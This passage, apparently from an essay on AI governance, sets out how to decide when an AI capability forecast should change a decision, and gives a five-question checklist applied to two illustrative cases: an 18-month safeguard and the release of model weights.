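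The company should therefore write down the task suite, the candidate curves, the weighting rule, the threshold and the deadline before the results come in. It should also write down what it will do if no usable result arrives by the deadline, because otherwise missing data will become a reason to wait longer. The sensible default is whatever the company would do on today's evidence.

A fixed rule can become absurd if something happens that none of the candidate curves allowed for. The company could let itself act earlier than the rule requires, but delay only with approval from someone who has no stake in the outcome. This reduces flexibility somewhat and will sometimes lead to an unnecessary safeguard.

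### A checklist

Claxton and colleagues turn their medical method into seven yes-or-no questions, ordered so that an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. The five questions below serve a similar purpose for AI forecasts. The middle column uses the previous section's example of an 18-month safeguard, and the right-hand column uses an invented case of a developer that wants to publish an AI model's weights.

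| Question | Starting an 18-month safeguard | Publishing an AI model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision could change? | Whether to build it. On today's evidence, the company should | Whether to publish. On today's evidence, the developer would |
| By what date? | Month 8 | No outside deadline, so the developer sets one, such as three months |
| Which result would change it? | Data that lower the probability of fast growth below 23% | Misuse above a stated rate while the AI model runs as a monitored service |
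| Can that result arrive in time? | Probably not. The chance is about 8%, and lower if METR publishes late | Probably, if the misuse is common enough to appear within three months |
| What does waiting cost? | Nothing until month 8, then 10 units if growth is fast | Three months of benefits to people who need their own copy |

The company should start the safeguard by month 8, in stages if it can. The developer should run the monitored service first, because a three-month delay is worth accepting for a chance to avoid an irreversible mistake. If no result could change the decision, or none could arrive in time, more work on the forecast won't help, and the decision maker should act on their current weights.
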